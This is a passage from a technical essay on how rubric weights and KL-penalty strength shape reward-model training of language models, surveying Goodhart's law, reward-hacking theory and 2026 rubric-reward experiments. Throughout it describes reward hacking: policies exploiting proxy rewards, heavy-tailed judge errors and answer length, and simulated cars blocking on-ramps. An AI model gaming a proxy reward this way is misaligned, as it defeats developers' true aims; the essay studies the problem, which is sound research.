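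McClelland calculated that if the true weight on stopping power was .7, equal weights would deliver only 65% of the best value. This doesn't show that Denver made a mistake, since nobody had established the true weights and the two sides disagreed about them. But by McClelland's scores, equal weights favored the side that cared less about stopping power. A person who gave it a weight of .3 would have lost only 2% of the value of their preferred bullet, while a person who gave it .7 would have lost 35%.

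## What optimization pressure does to a difference in weights

The Denver policymakers had to choose one bullet. Training a language model is more gradual, because it makes some answers more likely and others less likely. Optimization pressure is how far training moves the policy towards high-reward answers, and developers can limit it with the KL penalty.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

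The usual objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The policy that maximizes it has a simple form:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(R/β) / Z

Here R is the answer's weighted sum, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof that the policy in the formula is optimal. For any policy, the objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between that policy and the one in the formula. A KL divergence is zero for identical policies and positive otherwise, so every other policy scores lower on the objective. Real training only approximates this optimum, because there are too many possible answers to compute Z.

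When we compare two answers to the same question, Z cancels out. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities (their log-odds) gives

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + (difference in weighted sums) / β

In the opening example, answers D and E have weighted sums of 0.92 and 1.20 when accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and clarity 0.3. Suppose the starting model gives both answers the same probability. Training then makes E 1.3 times as likely as D at β = 1, and 17 times as likely at β = 0.1. Swapping the weights makes D more likely than E by the same factors, so the two weightings produce similar models at β = 1 and nearly opposite ones at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, weights as close as 0.52 and 0.48 make E 17 times as likely as D.

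A weaker penalty therefore increases the effect that any difference in weights has on behavior. This doesn't necessarily mean a greater loss for the developer, who may value D and E equally.

### When the scores follow a normal distribution

To calculate the loss, we need to know how the scores of all the starting model's answers are distributed. The easiest case is a joint normal distribution with means of zero and covariance matrix S. Its density at a list of scores x is proportional to exp(−½x′S⁻¹x). Multiplying this by exp(w′x/β), where w is the list of weights used in training, and completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same covariance matrix and new means:

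change in average scores = Sw / β

Each criterion's average moves by its covariance with the weighted sum, divided by β. A criterion with zero weight can therefore improve because it correlates with the others, and one with a positive weight can get worse.

The trained policy's KL divergence from the starting model is w′Sw/(2β²). If the developer's true weights are v, the average true value rises by v′Sw/β. To compare weightings at the same KL distance K, we set β to √(w′Sw/2K) for each of them, which gives

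gain in true value = √(2K) × σ × ρ(w, v)

where σ is the standard deviation of the true value among the starting model's answers, and ρ(w, v) is the correlation between the two weighted sums. Training on the true weights makes ρ equal to 1. Training on w therefore keeps a fraction ρ(w, v) of the gain available at that distance.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that with normally distributed rewards, no policy at distance K can gain more than σ√(2K). Training on the true weights achieves exactly this gain. The paper also shows that the gain stops growing once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. In its experiments, small reward models learned from the judgments of a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and a formula that includes both limits fitted the results closely.

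The table shows two standardized criteria at K = 0.5, where √(2K) is 1. The true weights are .75 and .25. Each pair of numbers is the change in the average scores on the two criteria, in standard deviations.

| Correlation between criteria | Trained with equal weights | Trained with true weights | Share of the gain that equal weights keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| .6 | .89, .89 | .98, .76 | 97% |
| 0 | .71, .71 | .95, .32 | 89% |
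| −.8 | .32, .32 | .96, −.61 | 55% |

When the criteria correlate .6, the two models differ somewhat on the second criterion, but the developer loses almost nothing by using equal weights. When the criteria correlate −.8, using the true weights makes the model worse on the second criterion, even though that criterion has a positive weight. Using equal weights improves the model a little on both criteria but achieves only slightly more than half of the available gain.

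The middle row has the same best option and the same 89% as McClelland's quarter circle. They match because the average scores a policy can reach within a fixed KL distance form an ellipse, which is a circle when the criteria are uncorrelated. A negative correlation stretches the ellipse in the direction where one score rises and the other falls, so the choice of weights matters more.

K does not affect the last column. Raising K from 0.5 to 8 quadruples every movement in the table, the difference between the two models, and the loss in standard deviations, but equal weights still keep 97%, 89% or 55% of the gain. In this model, then, negative correlation ends the flat maximum, but pressure alone does not.

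Developers often fix β instead of the KL distance, which makes equal weights look worse. If β is the same for both weightings, equal weights keep 94% of the gain when the correlation between criteria is .6, but only 31% when it is −.8. When the criteria conflict, the equally weighted sum varies little from answer to answer, so the same penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Part of the difference between two training runs with the same β may come from different amounts of optimization pressure.

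### Correlations that change as the policy moves

A normal distribution keeps the same covariances however far training shifts it. For other distributions, the formula is exact only for small steps. As the penalty weakens, the average scores move in the direction Sw, where S is the covariance matrix of the scores for the policy's current answers, not its initial ones.

Suppose the five answers in the opening example start out equally likely and the developer trains with weights of .5 and .5. Accuracy and clarity have a correlation of .8 at first. At β = 0.5, D and E together have 93% of the probability, and the correlation is about zero. At β = 0.25, the correlation is −.87. It falls because training has moved the policy onto the Pareto frontier, where the criteria conflict.

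If the true weights are .75 and .25, the equally weighted and correctly weighted sums correlate .99 over the five answers, so equal weights look almost perfect. But optimizing the equally weighted sum without a penalty leaves a policy that gives D and E equally often, which achieves 86% of the gain from always giving E.

More pressure can even lower the true value. Suppose the developer trains with weights of .3 on accuracy and .7 on clarity but wants .9 and .1. The two weighted sums initially correlate at .92. As β falls to about .35, the average true value rises from 0 to .93 because the policy stops giving the three weaker answers. As β falls further, D replaces E and the average true value drops to .78.

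This pattern is an example of Goodhart's law, usually phrased as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A proxy is a reward that only approximates the developer's true aims. Reward hacking occurs when a model does well by the proxy but badly by those aims.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the pattern in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. Each proxy blended the true reward with a randomly chosen one, so it resembled a reward with the wrong weights. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Some proxies consisted mostly of the random reward, so this figure probably overstates the risk from a modest error in the weights.

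They explain the falls by the angle between the two rewards. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, and each reward corresponds to a direction in the same space. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. If the angle between the rewards is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the solid also raises the true reward. When training reaches a face, it must turn to follow the face, and the new direction can lower the true reward. This is less likely when the angle is smaller. With one question and equally likely answers, the cosine of the angle equals ρ, so the angle is about 23 degrees in the example where the true value fell to .78.

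If a developer knows an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards, they can use the proxy reward gained from each further step to work out when it is safe to stop optimizing. Stopping there prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments. It also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because the rule guards against the worst true reward within that angle.

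### How far a starting correlation can be trusted

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the behavior of some base policy. It counts the result of training on a proxy as reward hacking only if the true reward ends up lower than the base policy's. The fall from .93 to .78 is not reward hacking by this definition, because the model is still better than it was at the start.

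In one simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. Under ordinary human driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Cars trained to raise the average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited. In an experiment with language models, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy. The true reward was 16.4 before training, 9.2 after training without a penalty, and 16.8 with the best KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues did not vary the weights on a fixed set of criteria, so these results show how badly a correlation can break down but not how often wrong weights are the cause.

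They also prove a lower limit on the true gain. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the new probability divided by the old, minus 1. It increases much faster than KL divergence when a policy favors answers that used to be rare.

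In the normal example with ρ = .97, this limit guarantees a gain of .70 standard deviations at a KL distance of 0.5, where the actual gain is .97. At a distance of 2, it guarantees only .23, while the actual gain is 1.94. At 2.5, it guarantees no gain. The normal model is much more favorable than the worst case, but a developer who knows only the starting correlation cannot tell which is closer to the truth. Recomputing the correlation on new answers during training would help.

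For agents that act over many steps, a KL penalty on each action may not keep behavior close to the base policy's. In a simulation of insulin treatment, small changes in individual doses added up to very different blood sugar levels. Laidlaw and colleagues could not improve on the base policy in this simulation with the per-action penalty, but they could by penalizing changes in the situations the policy reached.

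A newer response, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), trains the policy to do as well as possible under the least favorable true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. The designer then has to guess the correlation instead of choosing a penalty.

### Heavy-tailed scoring errors

So far we have assumed that the criteria measure what they should. But a judge or reward model makes errors, and under enough optimization pressure the size of its rarest errors matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that these rare errors can determine whether optimizing a measure helps the true goal, does nothing for it or harms it.

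A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying as close as we like to the starting model, by giving wildly overrated answers slightly more often.

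For example, suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. Scores over 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. Raising their frequency to once in a thousand adds about 1.5 to the average score, with a KL divergence of only 0.013. Raising the frequency of scores over a million to once in a million also adds about 1.5, with a KL divergence of 0.00003. If such scores are errors, users gain nothing, because the model answers almost exactly as before.

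This doesn't work when scores are normally distributed. Raising the average by one standard deviation takes a KL divergence of about 5 by making ten-standard-deviation scores common, but 0.5 by shifting the whole distribution.

Lowering the weight on the faulty criterion would not solve the problem. If the developer halves the weight, a policy can get the same reward from errors twice as large, and when the errors are heavy-tailed, errors of that size are not much rarer.

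Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found little sign of heavy tails. The scores of 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings of text that one of the reward models would overrate. A policy that gave the best string 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. A more powerful search might find worse errors. Even with heavy tails, training might not find the policies in the proof. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together.

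Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens. But independence is a strong assumption. In one of their examples, true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and a judge scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on answers within one standard deviation of average. Nearly all the answers with the highest scores are then middling ones that the judge overrated, so their average quality approaches 1 but never exceeds it. (The paper incorrectly gives the limit as 0.) Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence of this kind explains why true reward fell under strong optimization in earlier experiments, even though reward models seem to be light-tailed.

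Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. They model optimization as raising a threshold and keeping only the cases that score above it. If the goal and the error follow a joint normal distribution and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps improving as the threshold rises, even though its correlation with the score among the remaining cases falls to zero. So if the reward no longer correlates with quality among a model's highest-scoring answers, that doesn't show that optimization has stopped working. In another of their examples, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is low. Raising the threshold then drives the goal down to its minimum.

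### Bounded scores

Many rubric scores run from 0 to 1, which limits the size of any single error. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure they describe. But if the real stakes are unbounded, capping the scores causes a different error. For example, an agent that trades stocks for a capped reward has no incentive to keep a loss from growing once it reaches the cap.

Bounds on the rewards also change how optimization pressure affects a difference in weights. Suppose a model initially passes each of two independent pass-or-fail criteria half the time. At the KL-penalized optimum, the log-odds of passing each criterion rise by its weight divided by the KL penalty coefficient, β. The table gives the resulting pass rates.

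| β | Equal weights | Weights of .75 and .25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62%, 62% | 68%, 56% |
| 0.1 | 99%, 99% | over 99.9%, 92% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9%, over 99.9% | over 99.9%, 99% |

Under strong optimization pressure, the model meets both criteria almost every time, and the weights hardly matter. Similarly, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA found that models learned to write short answers even when the weight on length was low.

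If no answer can pass both criteria, more optimization pressure makes a difference in weights matter more. Optimization shifts the log-odds between an answer that passes only the first criterion and one that passes only the second by the difference in weights divided by the penalty coefficient β. With weights of .52 and .48 and β = 0.01, the odds favoring the first kind of answer grow about 55-fold, whereas equal weights would leave them unchanged. Developers should therefore check whether any answers do well on all the criteria before reducing the penalty.

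### Why no difference in weights is completely safe

Even when two weightings are close, there is almost always some change of policy that improves the reward under one and lowers it under the other. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. It shows that, in a finite environment where policies can act at random, two rewards avoid this only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same reward.

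One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The developer gives it a reward of 1 for each room, but the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the robot always cleans the same rooms, the equal rewards never rank a worse choice above a better one. But if the kitchen is really worth 3, cleaning the attic and bedroom (really worth 2.5) earns more reward than cleaning only the kitchen.

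Even the milder error is hackable if the robot can behave randomly. A robot that always cleans the attic, and also cleans the bedroom one day in ten, earns an average reward of 1.1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen earns 1. The first robot earns more reward even though its true value is 1.15 and the second robot's is 2.

Language models sample their answers, so the same reasoning applies to them. Unless two weighted sums are perfectly correlated, some change in the policy raises one and lowers the other. The theorem still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies.

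However, the theorem applies equally to a ρ of .999 and a ρ of .2, and it doesn't show how likely training is to make a harmful change. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for similar reasons and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. The theorem rules out a guarantee for slightly wrong weights, but the maximum could still be very flat.

### Building one weighting into a model

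Developers may also have to serve people with different priorities, or change their own after training. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) studies the loss from training a model on one weighting and then judging it by another, and calls this loss a "capability tax".

Gans compares a model at the KL-penalized optimum for the training weights with a system that keeps the starting model, learns which weights apply, and then picks the best answer that model could give. If the training weights and the new weights favor different answers and the KL penalty is weak enough, the trained model does strictly worse under the new weights, because it has concentrated its probability on the answer that was best under the old ones.

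In the opening example, a model trained with weights of .3 on accuracy and .7 on clarity ends up giving D almost every time. For a user who puts .9 on accuracy and .1 on clarity, D is worth .78 and E is worth 1.34, so the tax is .56. For a user with weights of .6 and .4, the tax is only .14. Gans proves that the tax is positive but not that it is large.

The comparison also favors the second system because it can search every possible answer without a penalty. Even a model trained on the user's own weights would fall short of it if any penalty remained. If we instead compare with a model trained on those weights at the same KL distance, the fraction of the gain lost in the normal model is 1 − ρ. When the true weights are .75 and .25 and training uses equal weights, the loss is 3% if the criteria correlate .6 and 45% if they correlate −.8.

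Gans recommends using a stronger penalty when priorities are uncertain, or applying the weights when the model answers. Building the weights in during training can still be better when there is no time to generate and compare many answers for each request.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes a way to apply the weights after training. Because exp(R/β) is a product with one factor for each criterion, a developer can change the factors without retraining. The system draws several answers from the starting model and picks one at random, favoring higher-scoring ones. In the simplest version, each answer's chance of being picked is proportional to exp(R/β), and the distribution of picked answers approaches the KL-penalized optimum as the number of answers drawn grows. The researchers also fitted the weights on a small set of questions with known answers,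 and report that this made the system less vulnerable to reward hacking on visual and mathematical questions.

The method can only choose among answers that the starting model produces. If scores follow a normal distribution, an answer at least three standard deviations above average turns up about once in 740 attempts, so matching a strongly optimized model this way could require hundreds of attempts per question.

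## Experiments with rubric rewards

In 2026, several research teams directly tested whether weights matter in training by training the same model several times on the same rubrics, changing only the weights. In some comparisons the weights made almost no difference, and in others better weights roughly doubled the improvement from training.

### Fixed weights that made little difference

*Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base to write its own rubric before answering a request. The requests came from OpenRubrics, a data set that includes a rubric for each request. One reward measured how well the answer met the OpenRubrics rubric, and another measured how well it met the model's own. A smaller format reward discouraged the model from writing very short rubrics that any answer would meet. The training used no KL penalty.

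The table shows the trained models' scores on three tests of following instructions, such as a limit on length. Before reinforcement learning, the average score was 53.2.

| Ready-made to self-written | IFEval | IFBench | InfoBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made only | 64.9 | 23.1 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| 5:3 | 65.1 | 23.1 | 83.1 | 57.1 |
| 1:1 | 64.7 | 23.1 | 83.6 | 57.1 |
| 3:5 | 65.6 | 24.8 | 83.2 | 57.9 |
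| Self-written only | 64.7 | 25.9 | 81.0 | 57.2 |

Yu and colleagues report that the three mixtures differ by at most 1.3% and conclude that the method is robust to the weights. The gap on IFBench is larger, at 1.7 points, but the scores are consistent with a test of 294 requests, in which case the gap would be five requests. The differences look larger relative to the improvement from training. The 5:3 mixture gained 3.9 points, which is 83% of the 4.7 points that the 3:5 mixture gained. Yu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so chance could account for all of these differences.

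Changing the weights should have only a small effect here. Even if the two standardized rewards were uncorrelated, sums weighted 5:3 and 3:5 would correlate .88. The rewards are probably correlated, which would raise that figure, because both rubrics describe what the same request asks for. Training on only one of the rewards is a harder test, and the two models trained that way still finished within half a point of each other.

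The trained models did differ in how well they wrote rubrics, which a developer who tested only instruction following would have missed. Yu and colleagues had the models write rubrics for a judge model, which used them to pick the best answers in a benchmark called RewardBench 2. The judge's accuracy was 74.6% with rubrics from the model trained only on ready-made rubrics, and 68.1% with rubrics from the model trained only on its own.

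The balance between the two rewards also mattered more for a smaller model. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 39.6 on IFEval and IFBench with only the ready-made rubrics and 43.2 with only the self-written ones. That gap of 3.6 points compares with 1.3 points for the 8B model.

A separate test varied the weights inside each rubric. OpenRubrics divides criteria into hard rules, such as a required format, and principles, such as being concise. The average score on IFEval and IFBench was 45.2 when hard rules had twice the weight of principles and 44.6 when the weights were equal. There was little room for a larger effect because scores with weights of 2 and 1 have a correlation of at least .94 with equally weighted scores when the criteria are standardized and uncorrelated.

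*Focal Reward* reports a similar comparison from training three models. Averaged over six benchmarks, one model scored 0.2 points higher with equal weights than with weights from GPT-4o, and the other two scored 0.6 and 0.9 points lower. Training with GPT-4o's weights improved the averages by 9 to 12 points, so equal weights kept at least 92% of the gain for each model.

### Weights from pairwise comparisons

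Yang and colleagues found larger effects with their method, importance-aware criteria weighting (ICW). They doubted that a language model could reliably weigh a whole rubric at once, so they had GPT-4.1 compare two criteria at a time and decide which, if either, should count for more in grading answers to a given question. The order of the options can sway a language model, so GPT-4.1 makes each comparison in both orders, and a criterion wins only if it is chosen both times.

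ICW then treats every win as the same ratio, for example 3 to 1. In the rubric with criteria for a correct answer, a heading and a friendly closing, correctness would presumably beat the other two, and they would tie:

| | Correctness | Heading | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Heading | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Closing | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 reproduce every ratio in this table. With these weights, the correct answer without a heading or closing gets 0.6, and the wrong answer with both gets 0.4. If a win counted as a ratio of 2 to 1, the weights would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the two answers would tie.

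Usually no set of weights fits every comparison. For example, if criterion A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by a ratio of 3, the first two results imply that A should have nine times the weight of C, but the third implies only three times. ICW resolves this by using the table's principal eigenvector as the weights. To satisfy its definition, the weights must be positive, and each criterion's weight must be proportional to the sum of the entries in its row, with each entry multiplied by the weight of its column's criterion. A win over an important criterion therefore counts for more than a win over a minor one. In this example, A, B and C get weights of 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14.

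Yang and colleagues prove that the eigenvector preserves the order of importance whenever the judgments do not contradict each other. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, there is no order to preserve, and all three get equal weights. The constant of proportionality measures the inconsistency. It equals the number of criteria when the ratios are perfectly consistent. With three criteria, it rises to 3.14 in the first example and 4.33 in the circular one. If the inconsistency is too high, GPT-4.1 repeats all the comparisons once, given its earlier judgments and reasons.

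The researchers tested the weights by scoring pairs of answers in which the better answer was already known. Every method used the same criteria and the same yes-or-no judgments from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the better answer scored higher, with ties counted as half.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Labels of Gunjal and colleagues | RRD-WU | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
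| RubricBench | 77.1 | 78.2 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 76.3 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

ICW improved on equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 points. The importance labels from *Rubrics as Rewards* also beat equal weights on all six benchmarks, though by only 0.1 points on JudgeBench. In Dawes's studies, weights copied from experts predicted worse than equal weights, so a language model's judgments of importance seem to help more here than the experts' did in those studies. But when GPT-4.1 assigned numerical weights to the whole rubric, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points on average and fell on two benchmarks.

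RRD-WU, which corrects for overlapping criteria but does not account for importance, did about as well as the labels. ICW accounts for both, because its prompt instructs GPT-4.1 to rank a duplicate or vague criterion below a specific and unique one, so some of its advantage over equal weights may come from less double counting. ICW's comparisons also require many queries (90 for a rubric with ten criteria), although the developer can reuse the weights for every answer to the same question.

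### A larger effect after training

Yang and colleagues then used the scores as rewards to train three models with GRPO. The questions came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the rubrics. The table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, after a statistical correction for answer length.

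| Model | Before training | Equal weights | RRD-WU | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7 | 19.1 | 20.4 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1 | 43.7 | 45.8 | 46.4 |

For the smallest model, equal weights gained 2.4 points, only 35% of the 6.8 points gained with ICW. ICW beat equal weights on all five measures for all three models. Across these 15 comparisons, equal weights achieved between 24% and 83% of ICW's gain, with a median of 48%.

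That is a bigger loss than the accuracy on existing answers would suggest. GPT-4.1-mini judged the criteria during training, and with that judge ICW's advantage over equal weights on the six benchmarks was smaller, between −0.3 and 1.8 points. The gap was largest on JudgeBench, where equal weights reached 58.9% accuracy and ICW reached 60.7%. By the earlier formula for how often two scores disagree about a pair, these accuracies correspond to correlations of .28 and .33 with true quality. The normal model from the previous section then roughly predicts that equal weights should keep 84% of ICW's gain at the same KL distance. The accuracies on the other benchmarks imply at least 95%. All 15 observed figures are below 84%.

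The prediction is crude, partly because benchmark designers often choose difficult pairs on purpose. Still, training seems to have widened a small difference in scoring. In the normal model, equal weights keep the same share of the gain however strong the optimization pressure is, so pressure alone would not explain the result. Pressure could explain it if the two weighted sums became less similar as the models' answers changed. Yang and colleagues report results only for the finished models, so we cannot see whether the gap grew during training.

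### Other possible causes

Equal weights may overvalue the same minor qualities across questions, because criteria about tone or formatting can appear in many rubrics while content requirements differ. Those errors would add up across the training data instead of canceling out. Unlike Yu and colleagues, who applied one ratio to every request, ICW sets new weights for each question and can emphasize its main requirement.

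The results for Qwen2.5-7B fit this explanation. Training with equal weights raised its ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval from 27.8% to 40.3%, but its length-controlled win rate rose only from 30.1% to 33.8%. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from longer answers. ICW raised the ordinary rate only slightly further, to 42.8%, but doubled the improvement in the length-controlled rate.

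Ties may also have held back the models trained with equal weights. With five yes-or-no criteria, equal weights allow only six different totals. If each answer meets each criterion half the time, independently of the others, two answers tie 25% of the time. With weights that give every combination of criteria a different total, they tie 3% of the time. When all eight answers to a question tie, GRPO gets no reward signal from that question, so equal weights may have produced less training in the same number of steps. The paper does not give the frequency of ties or the final KL distances. A run with random positive weights would have helped test this explanation, because random weights break ties without using information about importance.

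GPT-4.1 both chose the ICW weights and graded the finished models. If it has unusual views about what matters in an answer, the ICW models had an advantage. This can't be the whole explanation, because RRD-WU makes no use of GPT-4.1's views on importance and still beat equal weights on the length-controlled measure for all three models. (On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, it did slightly worse than equal weights for Qwen2.5-7B.)

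Yang and colleagues tuned the ratio for a win and the threshold for repeating comparisons separately for each ranking benchmark, and they do not describe using held-out data. This may have inflated the accuracies somewhat. But every ratio they tried from 2 upward improved on equal weights, so tuning probably explains only a small part of the ranking advantage.

They also report only a single run for each model and method. ICW came out ahead on all three models, so its advantage is unlikely to be pure luck, but its size is much less certain. Evidence for weights chosen by a language model is also mixed. In earlier experiments by Shen and colleagues, models trained with such weights did slightly worse than models trained with equal weights. Here, weights that GPT-4.1 assigned directly, averaged over repeated attempts, beat equal weights in 13 of 15 comparisons.

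### Moving weight to criteria the model still fails

*Focal Reward* changes the weights as the model improves, whereas the weights discussed so far stay fixed during training. For each question, a judge scores eight answers from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The method averages each criterion's scores, counting the better answers more heavily, and measures how far the average falls below a perfect score. It then multiplies the criterion's starting weight by roughly the square of that shortfall. If two criteria start with equal weights and average 9 and 5 out of 10, the shortfalls are 0.1 and 0.5, and the new weights are about 4% and 96%.

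The researchers trained three models on 10,000 general and 10,000 scientific requests from OpenRubrics. The table gives averages over six benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Equal, fixed | GPT-4o, fixed | Shifting, from equal | Shifting, from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.8 | 43.5 | 43.3 | 45.7 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.0 | 58.0 | 58.6 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.4 | 65.5 | 66.4 | 67.9 | 68.9 |

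Fixed equal weights kept 80% to 82% of the gain from weights that started equal and then shifted. The choice of starting weights changed the final models' scores by less than a point. *Focal Reward* also reports that weights from the two starting sets became highly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical proportions. However, the comparison used average weights for five groups of criteria, and with five weights a similarity of 0.9 can still hide large differences. For example, weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 have that similarity with equal weights.

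The benefit seems to have come from changing the weights during training. When the researchers calculated the shifted weights once at the start and then froze them, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.0 on the four general benchmarks, compared with 46.1 with equal weights and 48.6 with weights that kept adapting. The frozen weights could be very unequal, but they did about as well as equal ones, as the flat maximum would suggest.

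The shifting weights also changed what the model was good at. On general requests, Qwen2.5-7B passed 47% of the criteria it had originally found hard, compared with 39% after training with fixed weights. It did about as well as the fixed-weight version on the easy criteria, and its answers were 20% shorter. The average score over all criteria was 8.52 out of 10, compared with 8.48 for fixed weights, so a developer who looked only at this average would have concluded that the weights hardly mattered.

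In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) shift weight in the same direction but much more cautiously. They train models to answer medical questions and divide the criteria into groups by importance, with starting weights of 4, 5, 6 and 8. After each stage of training, they raise the weight of groups that the model fails more often than average. A group whose failure rate is 20 percentage points above average gains about 2% in weight. No weight can rise or fall by more than a factor of 1.2, and a less important criterion cannot come to outweigh a comparable but more important one.

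Fan and Yoon's method also rewrites unclear criteria, which reweighting cannot fix. In one example, the rubric required the model to ask where a patient lived, but the judge gave credit to an answer that only said guidelines differ between regions. To see how common such errors were, they deleted the required content from answers that had received credit. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 70%.

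Freezing both the weights and the wording of the rubric lowered the score by 3.2 points on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, and by 4.4 points on questions about dental X-rays. Fan and Yoon found that wording mattered more on HealthBench-Hard and weights mattered more on the X-ray questions. An effect from the weights would be surprising, because the changes to them are so small that the old and new weighted sums have a correlation of at least .98 if the criteria are standardized and uncorrelated.

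Each result comes from a single training run, and some are hard to explain. With the weights and wording frozen, the method scored 9.9 on HealthBench-Hard and 22.0 on the dental questions. Ordinary GRPO scored higher, at 10.6 and 23.2, although it lacked the method's other improvements, such as checks for evidence in the answer. When Fan and Yoon trained a new model on the final version of the rubric from the start, it scored 9.0 and 21.8, compared with 13.0 and 26.4 for the full method. They suggest that criteria emphasized late in training may be less useful at the beginning. That would agree with the frozen weights in *Focal Reward*, but differences between runs could also be responsible.

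If the pattern holds, the weights that best express a developer's priorities may not be the best for training. For example, correct spelling can matter a great deal to users but deserve little weight in a training round where every answer is already spelled correctly.

### Weights fitted to test results

Software projects often come with automated tests, so developers can fit the weights to test results. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used such tests to train Qwen 3.5 9B to fix bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol compared earlier attempts at each task, wrote a rubric for judging unfinished attempts, and weighted each criterion. The researchers noticed that these weights often overemphasized secondary behavior, so they searched for weights under which attempts that did better on the tests also scored higher on the rubric.

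The fitted weights agreed with the tests on 72.9% of 3,410 held-out pairs, compared with 66.4% for the original weights. This 6.5-point gain is larger than any ICW achieved over equal weights in the table above, but it probably overstates the value of better weights. The data was split by pair rather than by attempt, so the same attempt could appear in both the fitting and test sets. The search could also set weights to zero and kept at most six criteria per task, so it was choosing criteria as well as weighting them.

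On new attempts during training, the rubric scores agreed with the tests on only 60.9% of pairs. Yao and colleagues warn against comparing this directly with the earlier figure, because the model had changed by then and the rubrics were based on the old attempts. But prediction researchers also saw a drop on new cases when they fitted weights to small samples.

The trained model fixed 51.6% of the bugs, compared with 49.7% for a model whose reward came directly from the tests. This compares two kinds of reward, so it doesn't show how much the fitted weights contributed.

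### What a decisive experiment would need

Checking these results properly against the theory requires knowing how the criteria correlate, which Yu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues do not report. Anyone who uses RRD-WU already has the necessary covariances. Before training, a researcher could use them to calculate how similar two weighted sums are and predict what share of the gain equal weights should keep, then compare that prediction with the trained models. The calculation should use answers to the same question, and the researcher should repeat it during training to see whether the sums become less similar.

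The experiment should include at least four weightings of the same rubrics: equal weights, random positive weights, importance weights, and the importance weights assigned in reverse order. If the maximum is flat, the first three should produce similarly good models. The reversed weights would show how much badly wrong weights hurt the model. It would also help to compare models at the same KL distance, count ties, and use a judge that wasn't used to choose the weights. The judge should report scores for each criterion, because real differences didn't show up in the averages in two of the studies above.

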